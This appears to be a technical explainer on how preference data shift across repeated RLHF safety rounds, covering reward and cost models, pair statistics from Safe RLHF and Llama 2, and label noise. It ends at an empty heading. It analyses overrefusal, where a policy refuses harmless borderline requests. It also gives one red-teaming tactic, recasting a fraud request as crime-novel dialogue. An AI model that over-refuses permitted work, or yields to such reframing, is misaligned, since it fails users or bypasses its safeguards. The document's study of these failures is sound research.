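# How preference data shifts across repeated rounds of safety training

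## How repeated rounds of safety training work

Safety training makes a language model less likely to give harmful answers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Skill at predicting text has little to do with honesty or safety, as Song notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), so developers add a stage that rewards the behaviour they want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

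Developers often run this cycle several times. In the second round, the answers being compared come from a model that the first round has already made safer, so the preference data changes as training continues. One argument is that this change makes the scoring models worse, and that language models trained against them refuse too much while keeping some harmful behaviors that the labels no longer cover.

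### One round, step by step

A round begins with prompts. In safety training, many of these are deliberate attempts to get the model to produce something harmful, a practice called red-teaming. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure at the AI company Anthropic, where crowdworkers wrote the prompts in open-ended conversation with the model.

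The model being trained is called the policy. It generates an answer one word fragment at a time, sampling each fragment from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. The policy therefore defines a distribution over answers, and two answers sampled for the same prompt will usually differ.

To collect comparisons, Bai and colleagues showed the crowdworker two answers at each turn of the conversation. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest answer, while workers on the red-teaming task picked the more *harmful* one, which let them make the conversation as harmful as they could. The researchers mostly relied on the workers' intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

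The comparisons are used to train a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. It gives each answer to a prompt a single number as a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. This step needs no new human labels, so it can use far more prompts. Bai and colleagues used about half a million, most of them written by another language model. The reward model stays fixed during this step, while the policy's answers move further from the ones that people compared.

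The cycle then repeats. In what Bai and colleagues call "iterated online RLHF", they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy, mixed these comparisons with the older data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the result. They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks, though the comparisons from those weeks concerned only helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) ran three rounds aimed at safety, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, the researchers began each round by red-teaming the model themselves, and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original set had missed.

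### One prompt through two rounds

*SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts written for a safety project at Korea Telecom. In one, a user asks how to close their mother's bank account without her knowing. The answers that follow are invented, but they show how the same prompt can produce quite different training data.

In the first round, the policy has had no safety training. One sampled response lists the papers to take to the bank to close the account and suggests how to sign in the mother's name. The other declines because closing the account requires her consent. This is a mixed pair, since one response is unsafe and the other is safe. Almost any labeller looking for harm will choose the refusal, and from thousands of such pairs the reward model learns to give low scores to responses that help with fraud. Policy training then makes refusals more likely.

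In the second round, the model gives two refusals to the prompt. One is a single curt sentence. The other declines, suggests talking to the bank or a lawyer, and explains that a power of attorney lets a relative manage an account openly. This is a safe-safe pair, so labellers have to choose on tone, length or usefulness, and they may well disagree. Both answers come from the current policy, so the pair is on-policy data and accurately reflects the policy's behaviour. But it contains no example of the fraud that the first round trained the reward model to score low. Such examples remain in the training set only if the developers keep the old comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did.

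### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into numbers, most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller will prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ for a prompt $x$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Researchers can use these percentages to check the model's calibration. If it is well calibrated, labellers should choose the favoured answer in about 88% of the pairs for which the model gives 88%.

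The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If both scores rise by ten points, the prediction does not change, so comparisons alone do not determine what score makes an answer good enough or safe enough.

The ranking loss is the quantity that training reduces in order to find scores that fit the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

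In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Training therefore changes the reward model most on pairs it ranks wrongly or scores about equally, and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

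The policy has an objective of its own. Song gives the standard form, with an ideal reward where practice has to substitute the learned one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The first term rewards the policy $\pi$ for high scores. The second penalizes it for making an answer more likely than it was under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before this training. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

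The KL penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment. The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and a policy that moves far outside that range may produce answers that score well but are not good. Overoptimisation is when the learned score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. The protection the penalty gives depends on its weight. Bai and colleagues set the weight at 0.001, and their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. They thought it might be wholly unnecessary.

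Three methods for putting the scores to use recur in this literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, with a limit on how far any single update can go.
- Rejection sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues usually drew 16.
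- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. The log-ratio from the objective above serves as an implicit score, and the push is strongest on pairs that this score still ranks wrongly.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Bradley-Terry and PPO became standard because an influential 2017 paper on learning from human preferences popularised the approach, and that both rest on assumptions that a different design could drop.

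### Why safety often gets a model of its own

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons separately, then trained a single reward model on the mixture. Dai and colleagues kept the two separate throughout. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is more helpful because it complies with complete, well-organized instructions, while the other is less harmful because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. A labeller asked only which is "better" must decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and another labeller may weigh them differently.

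Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model. Comparisons alone don't show where the line between safe and unsafe falls, so the cost model's loss also uses the safe and unsafe marks to set that line at a score of zero.

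Policy training then aims to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost weighs against reward. It rises while the policy is over the limit and falls once the policy is under it, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight in advance. This method depends heavily on the cost model. If that model wrongly gives a harmless answer a positive cost, the answer adds to the cost that training is meant to reduce.

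### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons used to be the only workable source of preference data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that this changed quickly once models could produce synthetic data, which is far cheaper and easier to revise. Song describes the same move towards AI judges and adds that human raters often agree too little on hard reasoning and coding tasks to provide a clean signal. AI judges have faults too, such as favoring long answers and the output of their own model family.

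Judges now often apply a written standard. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which every category of risky prompt has a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. Each answer gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it follows the specification and one for how helpful it is. A refusal that includes an explanation and offers alternatives can score well on helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer that clearly violates the specification gets no reward even if it is useful, and a curt refusal gets little even if it is safe.

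This kind of scoring needs no second answer to compare with. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pairwise comparison combines every criterion into one verdict, while a rubric has the judge check each criterion separately and adds up the weighted results. Written standards also work for human labellers. Under the template that Han and colleagues gave their crowdworkers, the curt refusal in the bank-account example would get one point out of four, and the fuller one would get three, for the refusal, the referral to an expert and the general information. Labellers might have disagreed about this safe-safe pair, but it now has a clear winner because the criteria for a good refusal were set beforehand.

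People still take part in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of its crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data in the post-training mix, and OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 still lists human trainers as a source of training data. But much of the work has moved to models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave and why. The company said that Claude models use it to write training data and rank possible responses, and that the results can be used to train later versions. Other alignment training uses no comparisons. Anthropic has experimented with training on synthetic documents, including fictional stories, and on chat transcripts.

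Researchers still use repeated rounds. Han and colleagues ran three, each with new prompts, newly sampled answers and 6,250 preference pairs for DPO. The practice is less clear for the largest models. Anthropic's description of how it trained Opus 5 does not give a number of rounds, but one Claude model's rankings are used to train the next, which is a kind of round that spans model generations.

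The newer methods also limit where the argument applies. A judge that works from a written policy does not learn its standard from the latest batch of comparisons, so a change in that batch cannot distort it in the same way, though the judge may still misjudge answers. The argument applies fully when developers keep retraining a reward or cost model on comparisons between the current model's answers.

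### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Later rounds compare answers that are safer, and more similar to each other, than the answers in earlier rounds.
2. Such data leave the reward or cost model miscalibrated where it matters: on the answers that policy training favours, and near the line between safe and unsafe.
3. Training against that model produces overrefusal, meaning refusals or evasions where the request deserved an answer. The likeliest victims are borderline prompts, which are harmless but look harmful on the surface.
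4. The same training leaves blind spots, kinds of prompt or answer on which the scoring model is wrong and which the current labels do not cover.

Each premise can be true without the next. Answers may grow safer and more alike without the reward model getting worse, because the developers kept the old mixed pairs or because the model learned finer distinctions from close comparisons. A miscalibrated reward model need not change the policy's behaviour. If its probabilities are all too close to 50% but its rankings are right, rejection sampling would still pick the same answers. The reward model can also err towards leniency, and the policy would then comply too often. Overrefusal does not imply dangerous blind spots, since a policy that refuses everything gives no harmful help.

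Overrefusal after several rounds also doesn't show that the repeated rounds caused it. Someone with full legal authority to manage the accounts of a parent with dementia might ask a question very close to the one about the mother's bank account. If the model refuses to help that person after three rounds, it may have learned to refuse from the mixed pairs in the first round.

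## What changes in the data from one round to the next

Later rounds tend to compare answers that are safer and more alike than those in earlier rounds. The clearest evidence comes from the three rounds that Dai and colleagues ran on Alpaca-7B, where the share of pairs in which both answers were safe rose from 41% in the first round to 83% in the third. The policy had become safer, but the researchers had also changed the mix of prompts. In other projects, the labellers and their instructions changed as well. These changes can have opposite effects on the data, so it helps to consider prompts, answers, pairs and labellers separately.

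### Prompts

Prompts change because developers look for requests that the current policy still handles badly. Once a policy refuses to help someone close their mother's bank account in secret, a red-teamer might ask for the same steps written as dialogue in a crime novel. Both prompts could elicit the same harmful information, but a reward model trained only on direct requests may score answers to the fictional ones inaccurately.

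Dai and colleagues sorted each round's prompts into four groups. In the first round, 3,491 of the 5,318 prompts (66%) were "unsolved" safety prompts, presumably ones the policy still answered unsafely. By the third round, only 942 of 5,550 (17%) were unsolved, and "solved" safety prompts had grown from 379 to 2,471. Prompts unrelated to safety made up 27% to 30% of each round. The rest were red-teaming prompts, which the researchers added to keep the mix balanced, with 464 in the second round and 636 in the third.

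The choice of prompts affects how safe the resulting data looks. Solved prompts mostly produce safe answers, so keeping them raises the share of safe-safe pairs, while red-teaming lowers it. Dropping every solved prompt would probably have made the rise from 41% to 83% smaller, even with the same policy.

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a more gradual change at Meta. Their labellers wrote the prompts themselves, starting with relatively simple ones and making them more complex as the model improved. A reward model's scores for the answers fell from batch to batch, which the researchers took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. Their example uses helpfulness prompts, so it is less clear how much harder the safety prompts became.

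At Anthropic, safety prompts had disappeared from the data by the weekly online rounds. Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons from their starting model. With rejection sampling, they collected 52,000 more for helpfulness but only 2,000 more for red-teaming. The online rounds added 22,000 for helpfulness and none for red-teaming. These counts depend on which tasks the researchers gave their workers, so they cannot be used to tell whether a safer policy produces safer pairs.

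One problem is that the policy kept changing after the safety comparisons had stopped. Red-teaming accounts for 27% of the 162,000 comparisons in the combined data, and about 95% of those came from the starting model. Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues had found that their policy's answers to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range covered by the harmlessness data.

### Answers

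The answers in the data change from one round to the next because the policy that generates them changes. If a user asks how to get the most effective poison, an early policy might name one and explain where to buy it, while a later policy might decline and give the number of a poison-control centre.

On a fixed set of evaluation prompts, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the policy produced by the third round. The training data never became that safe. In each round, labellers judged answers from the latest policy available when the round began, so the third round used answers from the second-round policy and none from the final one. The pair counts show that 51% of the answers in the first round's pairs were unsafe, falling to 30% in the second round and 11% in the third. These percentages count two unsafe answers for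 each pair in which both were unsafe and one for each mixed pair.

Collecting more data does not by itself cause such a drop. *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) released two versions of a safety dataset. The second expanded the first from about 30,000 labelled answers to about 334,000 labels, but the unsafe share fell only from 57.32% to 55.36%.

It is harder to establish whether answers also become more alike, since two refusals can differ as much as the curt and fuller ones in the bank-account example. One reason to expect convergence is that reinforcement learning tends to reduce a policy's entropy, meaning it concentrates probability on fewer answers, as Bai and colleagues note. They worried that this would make the new comparisons less varied, so they collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

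Other teams took similar precautions. Touvron and colleagues drew the two answers in each pair from different model variants and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely wording. Dai and colleagues also varied the temperature and kept three to six distinct answers to each prompt. Developers therefore partly control how similar the answers shown to labellers are.

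The best evidence of convergence comes from the strength ratings in Llama 2. Labellers chose the better answer and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Over 14 weekly batches, the share rated "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving model, which made it hard to choose between two equally good answers. That explanation is plausible, but the prompts and the group of labellers were changing too. The batches also combine safety and helpfulness data, so although choices became closer overall, safety choices may not have. A similar trend would be hard to see in the Anthropic data, because Bai and colleagues left out every comparison where workers expressed the weakest available preference.

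A developer could try to restore some contrast by adding answers from other models, but *More is Less* (2025) suggests that this can make the trained model less safe. In its experiments with DPO, models resisted attacks best when they trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model. Training on answers pooled from several models worked less well, and using a stronger model's answers directly as the preferred ones produced the worst safety results. If this holds more widely, developers have good reason to keep sampling from the current policy even as its answers get safer.

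### Pairs

Safety training can change the make-up of pairs much faster than it changes individual answers. Let $p$ be the share of unsafe answers, and suppose for now that the two answers in a pair are independent. Then:

$$P(\text{both safe}) = (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{mixed}) = 2p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{both unsafe}) = p^2$$

These formulas give 22% safe-safe pairs, 49.8% mixed pairs and 28% unsafe-unsafe pairs for Alpaca-7B, whose unsafe-answer rate is 53.08%. For the final policy, whose rate is 2.45%, they give 95% safe-safe pairs, 4.8% mixed pairs and almost no unsafe-unsafe pairs. By this estimate, three rounds would cut the share of mixed pairs by about nine-tenths.

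The pairs that Dai and colleagues actually collected look different. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both answers safe | 12,811 (41%) | 18,786 (62%) | 27,639 (83%) |
| Mixed | 4,837 (15%) | 5,398 (18%) | 3,688 (11%) |
| Both answers unsafe | 13,687 (44%) | 6,339 (21%) | 1,973 (6%) |
| Unsafe answers | 51% | 30% | 11% |
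| Mixed pairs expected if answers were independent | 50% | 42% | 20% |

The share of safe-safe pairs doubled, as the premise predicts. Mixed pairs were scarce to begin with, became slightly more common in the second round, and ended only 24% below their starting number. Pairs with two unsafe answers fell the most, by 86%.

Losing pairs in which both answers are unsafe could itself matter, because labellers' rankings of those pairs give the cost model information about degrees of harm. For example, one answer to a question about poison might name a toxic household product, while a much worse one adds a dose and a way to hide the taste. By the third round, only about one pair in 17 contained two unsafe answers.

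A refusal, a vague answer full of warnings, and a useful answer to a harmless question can all be labeled safe, so the rise to 83% doesn't show how often the policy refused or hedged.

#### Why there were so few mixed pairs

The independence assumption fails because prompts differ. Imagine ten prompts, five of which always get unsafe answers and five of which always get safe ones. Half of all answers are unsafe, yet no prompt ever produces a mixed pair. Real prompts are less extreme, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. If $p_x$ is the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt $x$, and $\bar p$ is its average across prompts, the expected share of mixed pairs is:

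$$P(\text{mixed}) = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\operatorname{Var}(p_x)$$

The first term is the result under independence. The second term subtracts twice the variance of $p_x$. This variance grows as the prompts split into those the policy nearly always gets wrong and those it nearly always gets right.

Prompts unrelated to safety explain part of the shortage of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer in Dai and colleagues' first round, since they would usually produce two safe answers. If they always did, and every prompt contributed the same number of pairs, 21% of the pairs from safety prompts would be mixed, compared with the 41% expected if the safety of one answer were independent of the other's. About half of the expected mixed pairs would still be missing.

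Llama 2 has a similar gap. In its safety data, 18% of the pairs were mixed, with one safe and one unsafe answer, while 47% had two safe answers and 35% had two unsafe ones. Overall, 44% of the answers were unsafe, so if the two answers in each pair were independent, about 49% of the pairs would be mixed. Drawing the two answers from different model variants should, if anything, have made mixed pairs more common. These figures cover the whole safety dataset, so they don't show how the proportions changed over the 14 weeks.

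One cause is specific to Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues left out every pair in which the labeller preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would also prefer the safer response. That belief may not always hold. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices between two medical answers with their own safety ratings of those answers. Depending on the safety criterion, between 39% and 46% of votes went to an answer rated no safer than the other.

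Even so, the missing pairs are unlikely to explain most of the gap, and differences between prompts are the better explanation. For every 100 pairs that remained in Llama 2, 47 were safe-safe and 35 were unsafe-unsafe. If the safety of one answer were independent of the other's, there would have been about 81 mixed pairs to go with them. Only 18 remained, so the researchers would have had to discard 63. Labellers working under safety guidelines would then have preferred the unsafe answer in 78% of all mixed pairs, well above the clinical figures, which include ties and come from a different setting. Dai and colleagues' data also has an even larger gap in its first round, though they followed the labelling method of *BeaverTails*, which always ranks a harmless answer above a harmful one, so there was no need to discard such pairs.

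#### Why mixed pairs lasted

In the first round of *Safe RLHF*, an unsafe answer was paired with a safe one only 15% of the time. This rose to 30% in the second round and 48% in the third. As unsafe answers became rarer, each was more likely to be paired with a safe one, so the number of mixed pairs did not fall as quickly as the number of unsafe answers.

This probably happened because training first dealt with many prompts on which the policy consistently failed, leaving a larger share on which it failed only some of the time. Red-teaming may also have contributed by finding prompts near the edge of what the policy would refuse. The counts do not separate these effects.

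Each mixed pair needs an unsafe answer, so if 2.45% of answers are unsafe, mixed pairs still cannot exceed 4.9% of all pairs. A fourth round that used the final policy, with prompts and sampling like those in the evaluation, would therefore have had less than half the third round's share of mixed pairs. The shortage of mixed pairs that the argument depends on may be real, but in this project it would have begun after the last labelled round.

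### How much old data remains

A reward model may be trained on more than the latest batch. Pooling all three rounds of *Safe RLHF* would give a dataset in which both responses are safe in 62% of pairs, one is safe in 15%, and neither is safe in 23%, a much milder change than the third round shows on its own. Dai and colleagues trained separate "unified" reward and cost models on a balanced sample from all the rounds, but they used these to evaluate policies, not to train them.

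Pooling offers less protection when later batches are much larger. In Llama 2, the first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven weeks supplied only 20% of the total, and the last three supplied 45%. Touvron and colleagues trained their final reward models on all the batches, but comparisons from the later models greatly outnumbered the early ones. A developer who wanted the early comparisons to keep their influence would have to give them extra weight.

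### Labellers and guidelines

The same answer can be labeled differently from one round to the next if the labeling guidelines change. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to combine, and the policy lists them along with the gases they produce. Labelers might mark this answer unsafe under one set of guidelines because it describes how to make a toxic gas, but accept it as ordinary safety advice under another. A change in guidelines can therefore make the policy appear safer or more dangerous even when it has had no further training.

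The labellers changed in both large company projects. Touvron and colleagues added labellers over time, and the existing ones became more familiar with the work. Bai and colleagues warn that their group of crowdworkers changed and probably improved in quality. They also discouraged repetition, so experienced workers may have steered conversations towards more unusual subjects, which would have changed the prompts as well.

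Changing the instructions given to workers can also affect both the labels and the conversations. Bai and colleagues had red-teamers pick the more harmful answer. They later recommended having workers choose the better one instead, partly because their data contained little guidance on how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. A team that made this switch between rounds would get different labels. Its conversations would also be milder, because each chosen answer becomes part of the next prompt.

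Dai and colleagues had stronger controls. They checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted it only if the labels agreed with their own at least 90% of the time. Labelling could still drift under this rule, but hardly enough to explain a fall in harmful answers from 53% to 2%. Small differences deserve more caution. One person labelled each answer in the first release of *BeaverTails*, while each answer in the second received 3.34 labels on average. That change alone could easily explain the two-point difference in the unsafe share.

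These problems also limit what a newer dataset from the same research group can add. For *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 166,800 preference comparisons and labelled 46.0% of 265,000 answers unsafe. As the paper describes them, the answers come from Alpaca models that were built on different generations of Llama and given ordinary instruction training. The models were not the products of successive safety rounds, so the dataset is not the continuation of *Safe RLHF* that its name suggests. The guidelines had also grown from 14 categories of harm to 19, with three levels of severity, and people now labelled the answers jointly with AI.

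The lower unsafe share therefore cannot count as a continuation of the trend from 53% to 2%. The dataset also cannot show whether answers naturally grow more alike, because Ji, Hong and colleagues generated extra answers at a higher temperature and selected ones that differed from each other. A team could separate changes in the policy from changes in the labelling by including the same old answers in every round and having the current labellers judge them again. Any change in those labels would have to come from the labellers or their guidelines.

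## What a comparison between two safe answers can teach

In Dai and colleagues' third round, five pairs in six contained two safe answers. A label on such a pair gives a reward model little information about harm, because the two answers barely differ in it. They differ in tone, length, number of warnings and style of refusal, so the model mostly learns about those. Whether this is a loss depends on how much the model has already learned about harm, and on what labellers are supposed to reward under the guidelines.

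### How much information one comparison carries

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. The more of it a dataset contains about an unknown quantity, the more precisely they can estimate that quantity. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to a linear Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Each comparison between answers $A$ and $B$ contributes:

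$$p(1-p)\,(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)^{\top}$$

Here $\Phi$ lists an answer's features, and $p$ is the probability that the labeller prefers $A$. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how uncertain the choice is. It peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and drops to about 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

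The rest of the formula, the outer product of the feature difference with itself, shows how the answers differ. Its diagonal entries are the squared differences, one for each feature. If both answers are equally harmful, the harm entry is zero, and the label carries no information about the weight on harm, even if $p$ is close to 50%. Two identical answers differ in no feature, so although their $p$ is exactly 50%, comparing them yields no information at all, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out.

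Suppose the answers in a safety dataset have two features, harm and hedging (warnings, vagueness and refusals), each running from 0 to 1. Labellers dislike both, and the true weights are −3 for harm and −1 for hedging.

- **Mixed pair:** A user asks for the most effective poison. One answer names it and gives a dose (harm 1, hedging 0), while the other refuses (harm 0, hedging 1). The refusal leads by two points.
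- **Safe-safe pair:** A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to combine. One answer lists them (harm 0.1, hedging 0), while the other only urges caution and suggests asking a professional (harm 0, hedging 1). The list leads by 0.7 points.

| | Mixed pair | Safe-safe pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring answer | 88% | 67% |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.105 | 0.222 |
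| Information about the harm weight | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| Information about the hedging weight | 0.105 | 0.222 |

The safe-safe pair carries about twice as much information about hedging as the mixed pair, but only about a forty-seventh as much about harm.

The mixed pair also has a weakness. Its refusal is both less harmful and more hedged, so the label shows only the combined effect of both features. A weight of 0 on harm and +2 on hedging would also predict that 88% of labellers choose the refusal. A reward model with those weights would ignore harm and reward only hedging, and no number of similar pairs would reveal the mistake. The question about cleaning products would reveal it, because the model would predict that only 12% of labellers choose the list, when 67% do.

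Developers therefore need both kinds of pair. With 1,000 comparisons split evenly between them, the formula gives the harm weight a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.19. If only 5% of the pairs are mixed, the standard error rises to 0.49. If all the pairs are of one kind, developers cannot estimate the two weights separately. Even an error of 0.49 is small beside a weight of 3, so a reward model trained mostly on safe-safe pairs would still penalize harm. It would be less accurate about how much hedging a small reduction in harm is worth, and the better answer to a borderline prompt often depends on that trade-off.

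These figures depend on the features being known and fixed. Real reward models learn their features during training, and Shen and colleagues apply the formula only to the last layer of the network. The example shows how the type of pair can matter, but not how large the effect will be in a real system.

### How accuracy varies with the type of pair

The safety reward model for Llama 2 shows the same contrast in practice. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often the model scored the labeller's preferred answer higher.

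| Safety test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One safe and one unsafe answer | 94.3% |
| Two safe answers | 56.9% |
| Two unsafe answers | 59.9% |
| Preferred answer "significantly better" | 94.3% |
| "Better" | 76.3% |
| "Slightly better" | 65.7% |
| "Negligibly better/unsure" | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 64.5% |

On pairs of safe answers, the model did only seven points better than chance. It did almost as badly on pairs of unsafe answers, which can differ widely in how harmful they are. How close the two answers are may therefore matter more than whether they are safe, and many of the safe pairs were probably near-ties.

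Touvron and colleagues added a term to the training loss that trains the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.3% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, but only from 56.0% to 56.9% on pairs with two safe answers. More training on telling safe answers from unsafe ones does little to help a model choose between two safe answers.

Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. That makes sense while the policy still produces such answers. But once nearly all its answers are safe, most of the remaining improvement has to come from comparisons that the reward model ranks less accurately.

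#### Why overall accuracy can fall without the model getting worse

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of test pairs as well as on the model. Weighting the accuracies on mixed, safe-safe and unsafe-unsafe pairs by their shares of Llama 2's safety data (18%, 47% and 35%) gives 64.7%, close to the reported 64.5%. If 5% of the pairs were mixed and 95% were safe-safe, roughly what the final *Safe RLHF* policy would produce, overall accuracy would fall to about 59%, even with the same accuracy on each type.

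The model could even improve while its overall accuracy fell. If its accuracy rose by five points on both mixed and safe-safe pairs, its overall accuracy on the safer mix would be 63.8%, slightly below where it started.

The effect would have been smaller in the rounds that Dai and colleagues ran. Applying Llama 2's accuracies to their pair counts gives an overall accuracy of 64.0% for the first round, 64.1% for the second and 61.2% for the third. The change in the mix of pairs would account for a fall of about three points. A much larger fall would need another explanation, such as harder prompts, noisier labels or a worse reward model.

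At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained their final online preference model on data from every stage of the project, then tested it on held-out comparisons from each stage. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those collected with rejection sampling and 67% of those from the online rounds. All three figures come from the same model, so the decline is not evidence that repeated rounds damaged it.

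Bai and colleagues concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart. The subject matter may also have contributed, since the online comparisons included no red-teaming. All three figures would probably have been lower if the researchers had kept the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

### How reliable the labels are on near-ties

A reward model can't predict choices that labellers make inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

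Agreement rates like these limit how accurate a reward model can be. If a labeller picks the favoured answer with probability $q$, two independent labels agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 58.6% corresponds to a $q$ of about 71%, so even a perfect reward model could match no more than about 71% of those labels. Llama 2's 65.7% accuracy on "slightly better" pairs looks less poor compared with that limit. But the comparison is loose, because the repeated judgments concerned how a chatbot used personal memories, not safety, and only 29 of them began as slight preferences. The gap in agreement between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance.

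Different people also disagree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two annotators judging the same contest picked the same winner 72.1% of the time. This gave a kappa of 0.421, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons.

Annotators' hesitation may help identify the hard pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers. Those who went back and forth between the two at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators, while rereading was more common among those who agreed.

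#### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Random mistakes make close comparisons less informative. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels on near-ties flip at random, each label carries only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information. With 30% of labels flipped, that leaves 16%, so a developer would need about six times as many comparisons to learn the same amount. In the simulations in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), noisier labels made results vary more from run to run and led to higher regret, meaning that choices based on the learned model lost more of the true reward.

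Random mistakes pull the learned weights towards zero without favouring one style of answer over another, but systematic mistakes can favour one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistencies often lean in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may reflect real differences in values between the removed annotators and those who stayed, but it is too large to dismiss as noise that averages out.

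Ghafouri and colleagues think some unstable choices are still useful. Someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it. A choice is a problem when it reflects no preference, or when it changes with the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

Estimates of label noise vary widely between safety datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, but only 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, where people and AI share the labelling. Correct labels on close calls can also look suspicious, so the gap is weak evidence that one group of labellers was more careful than the other. Pan and colleagues also argue that noise depends on the example, and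 that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. If so, a dataset's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on near-ties.

#### What labellers disagree about

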